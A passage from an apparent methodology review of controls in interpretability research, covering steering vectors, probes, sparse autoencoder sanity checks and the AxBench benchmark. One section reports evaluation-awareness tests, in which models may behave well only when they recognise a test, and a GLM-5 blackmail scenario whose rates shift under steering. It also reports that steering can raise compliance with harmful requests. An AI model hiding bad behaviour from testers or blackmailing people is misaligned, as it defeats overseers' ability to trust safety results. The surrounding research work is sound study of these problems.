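The adjusted effect averaged 4.63 across the models and pairs of labels. An effect of that size multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other one by about a hundred, beyond any effect of the random vectors. By the usual standard, the vectors' direction clearly mattered.

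The researchers then kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. A vector that pushes towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that pushes towards the letter C should still favour C.

| Meaning of A, B and C | Push towards the original letter | Push towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
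| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

On these questions, the vectors mostly pushed towards letters. In two of the five rearrangements, they pushed slightly away from the intended meaning. But on a different collection of moral judgements, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

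The random vectors worked as designed, but they lacked both the meaning and the letter. Beating them ruled out the possibility that any random vector would produce the same effect, but the effect could still have come from either the meaning or the letter. Only a control that changed the meaning and kept the letter could separate these explanations. A researcher therefore has to define the active ingredient narrowly before building an inert control.

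Another way to narrow down the cause of a vector's effect is to build a second vector that shares only part of its contrast. The LessWrong post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector that contrasts an automated grader with a human one. The misalignment it produces might come from steering the model away from the idea of a human grader rather than towards automated grading. To test this, the researchers made a second vector by contrasting prompts that mentioned a human grader with prompts that mentioned no grader. Using it to steer the model away from human grading did not produce the misalignment.

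### Shuffled labels for probes

The usual inert control for a probe is the shuffled-label run that Aamir and Bin Adil used. Researchers should repeat every other step of the real procedure, including the choice of layer, and score the resulting probe on held-out examples.

With shuffled labels there is nothing real to learn, so the probe should be right about half the time on a balanced test. On 50 held-out examples, guessing typically misses 50% by about 7 points in either direction, so a 60% score from a probe trained on the real labels is only weak evidence that it learned anything. Repeating the shuffle a few hundred times shows how high a score luck can produce on this data set.

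If the shuffled probes average well above 50%, the procedure is leaking information about the test labels. For example, the researchers may have tried 28 layers and reported the one with the best test score, which will look good by chance even if every layer is useless. Shuffling can also remove structure that the control should keep. If ten examples come from one conversation and share a label, the researchers should move those ten labels together so that the shuffle breaks the link being tested but preserves the grouping.

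In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced an influential version of this idea, which they called control tasks. They were studying probes for grammar, such as classifiers that predict a word's part of speech from its activations. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels have no grammatical meaning, but a probe can still do well on new sentences by memorizing each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

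The two controls catch different problems. Shuffling labels example by example leaves nothing to learn that would carry over to new data, so a high held-out score means the experiment has a fault. If each word instead gets a fixed random label, a probe can memorize the labels and apply them when the same words appear in new data. A high score on this control therefore means the probe is flexible enough to memorize, and such a probe can score very well on the real task for the same reason.

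A probe doesn't change the model, so the unmodified model can't serve as a control. The nearest equivalent is a predictor that ignores the activations and gives every example the same score, based on how common the property was in the training data. Jung and colleagues used this to judge their probes for upcoming story events. Their probe for the OLMo model had an average precision of 0.701 on the next event, and the constant predictor scored 0.229 less, or about 0.47. Chance level for average precision isn't fixed at 0.5, so without the constant predictor a reader could easily misjudge how good 0.701 is.

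### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE's encoder determines which features are active in a given text. Its decoder holds a direction for each feature, and the SAE uses these directions to rebuild the activations. The supposed active ingredient is a set of learned directions that match concepts the model uses, together with learned rules for when each one applies.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three controls by setting one part at random and preventing it from learning freely:

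- In the frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction throughout training. Only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder, the texts that tend to activate each feature depend on random weights. Training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start at random and may move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

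They trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of the 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and on layer 16 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B. Each SAE had 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions, giving 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They trained all of the SAEs on 500 million tokens from OpenWebText. The controls had the same starting values, data order and training settings as the fully trained SAEs. Training a control also took as long as training a full SAE, about 12 hours on a single GPU.

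The researchers compared them on four standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Frozen baselines, headline score |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, a language model read texts that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of the feature. A second model used the description to guess which of 100 new texts activated the feature, when 50 of them did. The score was the second model's accuracy, averaged over 200 features. Some of the controls' features had sensible descriptions, such as words expressing kindness.

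Sparse probing tests whether a single feature can detect a concept, such as a positive review. The researchers pick the feature that best separates examples with the concept from examples without it, and train a small classifier on that feature alone. With 73,728 features to choose from, one may fit well by luck.

Causal editing tests whether changing features alters one fact and leaves others alone. The researchers transfer some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

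The near-ties in the table mostly come from the soft-frozen decoder, which is the least random of the three controls. A cosine of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it leaves room for a good deal of learning. A direction that keeps this cosine with its start can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,u$$

where $d_0$ is the random start and $u$ is any direction at right angles to it. Training is free to choose $u$. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02, whereas a soft-frozen feature can reach 0.6 with almost any target.

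The strictly frozen versions did worse on some measures. With 160 active features, the frozen decoder explained 0.58 of the variance and the frozen encoder 0.60, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained SAE. On causal editing, the frozen decoder scored between 0.57 and 0.62 and the frozen encoder 0.63. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. The strictly frozen SAEs improved on that baseline by roughly a third to three fifths as much as the fully trained SAE did. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

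The strict controls did best on sparse probing, where guessing would score 0.50. With 225 active features, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 0.65. These scores strongly support the researchers' case that, on this measure, having many features can substitute for learning the right ones.

If a trained SAE scores about the same as a partly random one, it may have learned little of value in training, or the measure may be unable to detect what it learned. Drug researchers call the second problem a lack of assay sensitivity. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where the right answer is known.

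Korznikov and colleagues invented 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated artificial activations, each a mixture of about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE and checked which true directions each had found. When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types explained 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found between 7% and 9%.

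These results are strong evidence against reconstruction as a measure, since SAEs with the same score differed about fivefold in how many true features they found. They are less direct evidence about the other three measures, which the researchers did not test on the artificial data. The researchers also assumed that features occur independently of each other, which is unlikely in a real language model. They describe their work as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and their evidence fits that description better than a claim that SAEs learn nothing.

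The controls also differ from a true placebo because part of each one is still trained. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder still adapts to 500 million tokens, and when the encoder is frozen, the decoder still learns a direction for every feature. This is like a placebo pill that contains a small dose of the drug, so the gap between the two arms understates the effect of the full dose. A large gap would be good evidence that training the frozen part mattered, but a small one could mean that the remaining parts learned to compensate. A control closer to inert would leave both parts random, or would train an ordinary SAE on a language model with random weights. The first would probably reconstruct activations so badly that it would be easy to beat, which may be why partly frozen versions are more informative despite their ambiguity.

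The researchers also repeated the training at only one level of sparsity, using three random starts. The scores at the other levels and the interpretability scores come from single runs, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in either direction deserve little attention.

### Controls that changed the model's behaviour

Random vectors sometimes do almost nothing. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), a random direction moved the judged score by about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the strength used for the real vectors. This check covered six combinations of conditions and used a single random draw.

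Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) that steering vectors made for traits with no explicit connection to refusal can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The most troubling case is a test that AI companies use to decide whether to trust their own safety results. A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognizes the test, which is known as evaluation awareness. To check for this, researchers steer the model away from that recognition and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the *System Card* (2025), includes such a test. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic steered with SAE features related to evaluation and with vectors from contrasting statements, such as one calling a scenario fiction and one calling it real. Steering made the model say less often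 that it was in a test.

The result is hard to interpret without an inert control. If the steered model behaves worse, it may have been hiding bad behaviour from its testers, or the steering may have damaged its good behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a later Anthropic system card, which reported that random controls had "substantially smaller effects" than the main vector. This suggests that the main vector's direction mattered.

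In 2026 a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. Like Anthropic, they added vectors at every layer at once. They checked that the model still worked by testing it on mathematics and tool use. The intended vectors contrasted evaluation with real use. For controls, the team used pairs of sentences unrelated to either, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence ending in "top shelf".

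According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one of the intended vectors did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically produced blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf produced none, and the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Smith's article is an AI-generated summary and gives no blackmail rates, so it supports only a rough comparison of the effect sizes.

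The book vector also had opposite effects when added and subtracted, which undermines a check described earlier. Jung and colleagues found the same pattern with their direction, and mere disturbance would be unlikely to cause it. When this pattern is consistent, it is evidence that the vector's line through activation space matters to the behaviour, but not that the vector works through the concept its makers had in mind.

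A book vector might have a large effect even though Anthropic's random controls had small ones, because the models differ and the strengths may too. A random direction also mostly misses the parts of activation space that a model uses, while the difference between two real sentences comes from the model's own processing and so is more likely to run through those parts. A vector made from a single pair of sentences also keeps that pair's peculiarities, which would average out over many pairs.

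It is also possible that the book vector was a bad control because, like the intended vectors, it changed GLM-5's awareness of being evaluated. It did change how often the model mentioned being evaluated. If evaluation awareness affects blackmail, any vector that changes awareness should change blackmail too, whatever sentences it came from. In that case the theory behind the intended vectors could be right. Alternatively, both vectors may have affected blackmail in some other way, and changed the remarks about evaluation as a side effect. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. Smith reports that the team still thinks Anthropic's tests probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation, but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

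If a vector outperforms random vectors, its direction matters. Outperforming vectors made from a varied set of unrelated sentence pairs is harder, but it is better evidence that the vector's particular contrast matters.

### Checking a control before relying on it

A control meant to be inert may still have an effect, so the experiment has to measure what it does. If the control is a random vector, the experiment has to test several draws, because any single vector may have an unusually weak or strong effect.

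Suppose again that the untouched model flatters on 60 questions out of 100 and the steered model on 40. Here are two invented sets of results for ten random vectors:

| | Flattering answers with each random vector | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow spread | 58, 52, 61, 49, 56, 55, 60, 47, 57, 55 | 55 |
| Wide spread | 70, 38, 62, 41, 66, 59, 36, 64, 57, 57 | 55 |

The averages are identical, so subtracting the average attributes a difference of 15 answers to the steering vector's direction in both cases. In the narrow set, the steered model's score of 40 is lower than any random result. In the wide set, two random vectors reduced flattery more than the steering vector did. A researcher who had drawn only the random vector that scored 70 would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had drawn only the vector that scored 36.

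Researchers should also compare each draw separately with the untouched model. In the wide set, the effects of individual vectors ranged from raising the score by 10 to lowering it by 24. Some of these changes cancel, so the average moved by only 5, which makes the controls look far more inert than they are. Averaging the book vector's effects in the two directions would be misleading for the same reason.

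The intended vector's place among the random ones gives a simple measure of how surprising its result is. If $k$ of $n$ random vectors do at least as well as the intended one, then

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{n + 1}$$

is the probability of ranking that high if the intended vector were just another random draw. The wide set gives 3/11, or 0.27. The narrow set gives 1/11, or 0.09, which is the lowest value that ten draws can produce. Five draws can't go below 0.17. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19, and since each extra draw costs only computing time, there is seldom a good reason to stop at one. Researchers with few draws can also report how many standard deviations separate the intended vector from the average random one. In the narrow set the distance is about 3.3, although ten draws give only a rough estimate of the spread.

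Many draws don't help if each score is noisy. With 100 questions per arm, and treating the arms as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a control and the untouched model is about plus or minus 14 points, so a control that appears to change nothing could be changing the score a good deal. As in a non-inferiority trial, researchers should decide in advance how large a shift they would tolerate, in either direction, and check that the whole interval falls within that range. To rule out shifts of more than 5 points, they would need at least 700 or so questions per arm, or somewhat fewer if comparing the arms question by question removes much of the noise. Rerunning the untouched model with new random seeds shows how much the score varies without any intervention.

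These checks must cover the strengths the experiment will use. A random vector that is harmless at low strength may garble the text at high strength, and Smith reports that the effects on GLM-5 did not always grow steadily with strength. Researchers can plot results for the untouched model, the random vectors and the intended vector at every strength, and include a general test of ability, as the AISI team did. If the random vectors start to change the behaviour at the same strength that makes the model start failing at mathematics, the likely cause is damage to the model.

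Discarding a control that turns out to have effects, then drawing others until one looks inert, would bias the experiment. A random vector selected for doing nothing doesn't fairly represent random vectors, and any intended vector will look good beside it. It is better to keep every draw and report the full spread. For unrelated sentences, this means choosing the pairs before seeing any results and including those that turn out to matter, like the book on the shelf.

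## Testing steering against a written instruction

The benchmark *AxBench* compared steering with written instructions on a large scale in early 2025. It tested 12 ways of making a model bring up a chosen topic, and prompting worked best. Other researchers have since argued that the benchmark understates what sparse autoencoders can do, and some newer steering methods score higher than its prompts did.

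### Bringing up a concept on request

The model has to work a concept into its answer to an unrelated question. For example, it might have to explain natural selection while expressing "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". This task has little practical use, but it lets researchers test hundreds of concepts with a single procedure.

The researchers steered the chat versions of two Gemma 2 models, the two-billion-weight model at layers 10 and 20 and the nine-billion-weight model at layers 20 and 31. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes short descriptions of the features in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Language models wrote most of these descriptions. Some are concrete, such as C++ syntax, while others could apply to almost any text, such as "statements about the nature and condition of entities". *How Controllable Are Large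 Language Models?* (2026) notes that concepts from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that the benchmark's questions come from a general collection and were not written for each concept.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 example answers that included it. The researchers contrasted these with 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model they planned to steer, using the same ordinary answers for every concept. The 144 examples cost less than a cent per concept.

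GPT-4o-mini also wrote the rival prompts. For each concept, the researchers used a fixed template to ask it for a prompt that would make another model include related content even if it "seems out of context". For the concept of enjoyable experiences, it wrote a paragraph suggesting, among other things, that an answer about the weather might describe the joy of a sunny day. The researchers put this paragraph before the user's question and did not change the other model's activations. They don't mention tuning the prompts. Other papers have reused the template, including *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which used a DeepSeek model to write the prompts.

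The steering methods add a direction to the activations at one layer, but they find that direction in different ways:

- Difference-in-means builds its vector in the same way as the flattery vector, from answers with the concept and ordinary answers.
- The probe method steers with the direction of a linear probe.
- The SAE method steers with the direction of the feature whose description supplied the concept.
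- ReFT-r1, which the researchers invented for this benchmark, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to make the example answers more likely.

They also finetuned the models with LoRA and with LoReFT, which keeps the weights fixed and trains small edits to the activations at several layers.

For each concept, the researchers sampled ten questions and generated answers at 14 steering factors from 0.2 to 5, where a factor of 1 matched the highest activation recorded for that concept. They chose the factor that scored best on five of the questions and reported its score on the other five, so a lucky result when choosing the factor could not inflate the reported score. Prompting and finetuning have no steering factor, so the researchers scored one answer to each test question.

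This procedure let the steering methods adapt to each concept, which the prompts could not do. But the tuning may also have made steering less effective, because for methods that can both detect and steer, the researchers chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by how well the method detected concepts.

### How the judge scores an answer

GPT-4o-mini gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, based on whether it included the concept, was relevant to the user's question, and was fluent. The researchers asked for separate grades because a judge giving one overall grade tended to overlook a missing concept.

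They combined the grades with a harmonic mean. With $c$ for the concept, $i$ for relevance to the instruction and $f$ for fluency,

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

and $H$ is 0 if any grade is 0. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 1.5. Grades of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. A model that answers perfectly but never mentions the concept therefore scores 0, as does one that repeats the concept's name and ignores the question.

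Jørgensen and Hansen used the same scoring and give an example of an answer that scored 1.5. They asked a model how to say "good evening" in French while steering it with a feature for alcohol. The model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency.

An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. Because every nonzero score is between 1 and 2, the share of a method's answers that scored above zero must be between half its average score and the full average. That share is between 8% and 17% for an average of 0.165, and between 45% and 89% for an average of 0.894.

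### The results for steering and detection

The researchers also tested most of the methods as detectors, which had to tell texts containing a concept from texts without it. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the averages over the four layers:

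| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE at steering. It also did better on 94.5% of the concepts, counting a tie as half a win. On the question about natural selection, the prompted model compared evolution to an artist revealing a sculpture and scored 1.5. The model steered with the SAE feature described natural selection as "a resounding success", praised its enthusiastic participants, and scored 1.2.

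Most of prompting's lead came from the larger model. At layer 10 of the smaller model, LoReFT scored 0.701, prompting 0.698 and ReFT-r1 0.633. On the larger model, prompting scored about 1.07, LoReFT scored 0.78 at best, and ReFT-r1 did no better than it had on the smaller one. The larger model is probably better at following instructions, which would help prompting more than steering. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a steering method that matches prompting on a small model may not match it on a large one.

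With every steering method, a higher steering factor strengthened the concept but made the answers less relevant to the question, so they lost points for relevance.

The ranking changed for detection, where difference-in-means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 did best, with no statistically significant differences between them. The prompt did slightly worse, but in this test it was given to GPT-4o-mini, which read each text and graded the concept from 0 to 2 without using Gemma. With only three grades, many texts get the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success, so the coarse scale may have lowered the prompt's result.

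The bag-of-words detector takes the least compute of the baselines in the table. It counts the words in a text and fits a simple classifier to the counts, without using a model's activations. It still reached 0.914, far above the SAE and only 0.028 below the best method. *AxBench* says that the detector exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples with the concept and Gemma wrote the ones without it, so a detector could have learned to recognize which model wrote a text. That would help less on the test set, which also includes difficult negative examples from GPT-4o-mini that use a word related to the concept in a different sense.

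The gaps widened when the concept was rare, as most concepts are in real text. The researchers added 3,600 negative examples so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. They measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that are flagged). At layer 10 of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for difference-in-means, from 0.88 to 0.53 for the bag of words, and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE.

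The linear probe was second-best at detection but almost the worst at steering. SAE features show the same mismatch. Using the labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept raised average detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A detector can use any clue that accompanies a concept, but pushing the activations towards that clue won't necessarily produce the concept.

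### No untouched model and no random vectors

*AxBench* reports no steering score for the untouched model or for random vectors. The weakest steering it tested used a factor of 0.2.

The main result doesn't depend on these missing arms. Prompting beat SAE steering by a wide margin on the same task, so the test had assay sensitivity.

But without a score for untouched Gemma, the benchmark can't establish that the weakest methods had any effect. An untouched model will usually fail to mention the concept and score 0, but its average is probably above zero because some concepts are so general that ordinary answers contain them by accident. The linear probe and two methods based on the main directions of variation in the activations scored between 0.08 and 0.13 at every layer. If untouched Gemma also scores about 0.1, those three methods had no effect and the SAE's 0.165 is mostly accidental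 too, but if it scores 0.01, all four methods work occasionally. Without random vectors for comparison, we also can't tell how much of the score for difference-in-means came from the vector's direction.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) tested steering on another benchmark, IFEval, where a script checks whether an answer obeys a formatting rule. With no steering and no instruction about the format, the smaller Gemma 2 model happened to obey the rules 10.6% of the time. Adding a fixed, trained vector at one layer raised this to 10.7%. Without the unsteered figure, a reader might think the vector worked one time in ten. The paper describes that vector as closely resembling ReFT-r1, the best of the steering vectors in *AxBench*.

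### Choosing better SAE features

The comparison put SAEs at a disadvantage. All the methods started from Neuronpedia's description of a feature, which can be wrong. Prompting uses the description itself, and the trained methods learn from examples written to match it, but the SAE method has to use the original feature, even if that feature does something else. *AxBench* acknowledges that poor descriptions explain at least part of the SAEs' low scores.

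The researchers also had to steer the chat version of the smaller model with SAEs trained on the model before its chat training. This probably mattered little, since SAEs scored about the same on the larger model, where the researchers had one for the chat version.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that the benchmark used the wrong features. Neuronpedia's descriptions are mostly based on the texts that activate a feature, but a feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily make the model write about it. For example, a feature in layer 8 of the smaller Gemma model responds to "primary", but turning it up had no visible effect at first and then made the model repeat "school" over and over. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", and at moderate strength it made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

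Their test for finding the second kind of feature takes one run of the model:

1. Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into words. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, such as "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly.
3. Check how far the best-placed token from the list has risen in the model's predictions. The output score combines that token's rank and probability, and is close to 1 if the model is almost certain to write it next.

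Features with high output scores are mostly in the later layers. When Arad and colleagues kept only features scoring above 0.9, steered texts contained about twice as many of the promoted tokens. As an inert control, they discarded the same number of features at random, which brought no significant improvement. This is good evidence that the output score identifies features that affect the text, although it is partly circular, because both the score and the outcome count the same tokens.

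The *AxBench* task is a more independent test. On the larger Gemma model, Arad and colleagues obtained these scores, shown with the earlier ones for comparison:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features, Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1, Arad and colleagues | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, *AxBench* | 0.630 | 0.401 |
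| LoRA, *AxBench* | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt, *AxBench* | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly the difference between the first and third rows. But the second row is already well above the first, before any feature selection. They suggest that different questions or an unstable judge could explain this gap. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini.

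They also averaged each of the three grades over five answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas the usual procedure is to take the harmonic mean for each answer and then average. Averaging the grades first can never lower the result, and it can raise it a great deal. For example, if one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2, each has a harmonic mean of 0, so the usual result is 0. But the averaged grades are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

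Comparing the second and third rows avoids these problems because both use the same judge and calculation. Selecting features improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. These are still generous estimates, since the selected features cover only some of the concepts, possibly the easier ones. Selection doesn't help with a concept whose feature has a low output score. Choosing features by their effects seems to improve SAE steering, but by less than the headline figure suggests, and the resulting score is still about half that of prompting.

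### Choosing better descriptions

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAE features but replaced their descriptions. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and treated a high share as a prediction that the post had a given tag. They matched features to tags using a version of F1 that makes rare and common tags comparable, set to penalize false positives heavily. Then they dropped tags with few posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

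They steered the larger Gemma model at layers 17 and 32, using 20 questions and 20 strengths for each feature. For several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

*AxBench* chose a steering factor for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all features and present individual tuning as an improvement. Their study used more questions to choose each strength, but individual tuning does not explain why the two results differ.

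The claim that SAEs match LoRA is weaker than it sounds, because the LoRA score came from models trained on Neuronpedia's concepts, while the SAE features had to produce forum tags, which are simpler and clearer. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, as one would expect if the tags are easier. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on them, so their LoRA score is in effect an external control.

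There is better evidence that the new descriptions helped. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features using the old Neuronpedia descriptions, and the scores were close to the original SAE results, so their procedure was not simply more lenient. On the concept grade alone, the features were far behind prompting with the old descriptions but came close to it with the new ones. So the features did bring up the right topic, and steering lost its remaining points on relevance and fluency.

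Removing the output score from Jørgensen and Hansen's feature selection made only a modest difference, which is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Arad and colleagues report at layer 20. Most features that matched a tag well also steered towards it. Yet in *AxBench*, choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering. Two differences between the studies could matter. *AxBench* had 144 mostly machine-written examples per concept and looked at a feature's highest activation in each text, while Jørgensen and Hansen used many human posts and looked at how often a feature was active.

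The judge adds some noise. In one case, a model steered towards "training" kept writing "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people would give somewhat higher grades than GPT-4o-mini, but found no clear bias towards any method. The results may also be specific to Gemma, because Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with SAEs.

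In both studies, the researchers chose concepts that the SAE represented well. That is reasonable for testing whether SAE features can affect a model's behaviour. It is less helpful to someone who starts with a concept and wants to steer a model toward it, because the SAE may have no good feature for that concept, whereas a prompt can name any concept.

SAE steering became famous through Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration Anthropic released in May 2024 in which a model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A later attempt to reproduce this with the Eiffel Tower and Llama 3.1 8B is a useful comparison because it tested one concrete concept with a carefully tuned feature. On 400 questions, the steered model averaged 0.44, while the same model given a one-paragraph instruction instead averaged 1.67. The best steering strength was about half the typical length of the activations at the steered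 layer. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering produced gibberish. Discouraging repetition made the text more fluent, but steering with eight Eiffel Tower features at once was barely better than using one. Both scores are higher than the averages in *AxBench*, which used a different judge. This again suggests that clear concepts are easier for both steering and prompting.

### Methods that score higher than the prompts

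Some newer steering methods have overtaken the prompt scores from *AxBench*, although none of them uses SAE features. Heyman and Vandeputte collected these results for layer 20 of the two Gemma models:

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS, LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
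| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Wu and colleagues, who also created *AxBench*, published a later method called RePS in 2025. It trains the steered model on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, to prefer the one with the concept. With a single vector, RePS scored higher than ReFT-r1 but lower than prompting. With LoReFT, it scored higher than prompting on the smaller model but much lower on the larger one.

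HyperSteer, also from 2025, trains a second network that takes a description of a concept and produces an edit to the activations. It slightly outperformed prompting on both models.

Heyman and Vandeputte developed A-PSR by studying how a prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the same answer through a model with and without the steering prompt and subtracted the activations at each token. The prompt's influence was strong at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could have gone in a different direction, and weak on many other tokens. Ordinary steering, by contrast, pushes equally hard on every token.

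Their method therefore makes the size of the push depend on the activation $x$ at each token:

$$x + \alpha \,\max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ the overall steering factor. The expression $w \cdot x + b$ is a small linear probe that sets how strongly to steer the current token, with no steering if the result is negative. A-PSR does this at every layer. Training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ so that the steered activations match those the prompt would have produced. Someone therefore still has to write a prompt first.

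A-PSR beat prompting because its answers included the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were also noticeably less relevant to the question. Heyman and Vandeputte copied the prompt scores from the earlier benchmark, but those scores appear to be reproducible. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a new set of prompts averaging 93 tokens scored 1.079 on the larger model, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If that is the spread across 500 concepts, each average is uncertain by about 0.01. HyperSteer's lead of 0.016 on the larger model could then easily be chance, while A-PSR's lead of 0.045 probably isn't.

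Finetuning has improved too. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on 500 of the benchmark's concepts with the smaller Gemma model, where the original LoRA scores were about 0.64. Differences in procedure may explain part of the gap, but the original LoRA was evidently far from the best that finetuning can do on that model. This is another reason to be cautious about the claim that SAEs match LoRA, although that claim concerns the larger model. The paper also reports 0.867 for a second trained method, a "shift adapter". Training it at a higher rate made it slightly better at steering but worse at detection, which fits the earlier finding that the two abilities don't go together.

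So the original conclusion that prompting outperforms every steering method no longer holds on this benchmark. However, A-PSR's lead is small, and it used 72 training examples per concept but was compared with an untuned prompt.

A-PSR also did well at producing personality traits. Heyman and Vandeputte steered three models towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, and adjusted the steering strength until the answers were as coherent as prompted ones. A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 71.6 for prompting. On two Llama models it beat prompting by a point or less. Difference-in-means at a single layer scored between 29 and 35. A method that is good at producing an unwanted trait may not be equally good at suppressing one.

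Prompting did better than steering on the formatting rules in IFEval. On the larger Gemma model, compliance was 85.7% with prompts and 71.9% with the best version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method. On three smaller models, the two were within about four points of each other. Some rules include a number, such as how many sections to write, and one vector per type of rule cannot specify that number.

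The most practical result from IFEval came when Heyman and Vandeputte combined steering with the instruction. On the smaller Gemma model, the instruction alone produced 66.8% compliance. Adding the fixed vector raised this to 74.2%, even though that vector had almost no effect by itself. Adding a single-layer version of their own method raised it to 83.2%, while coherence fell from 88.6 to 84.5 out of 100. They did not test the instruction with a random vector, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trained directions.

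## Testing detectors against a linear probe

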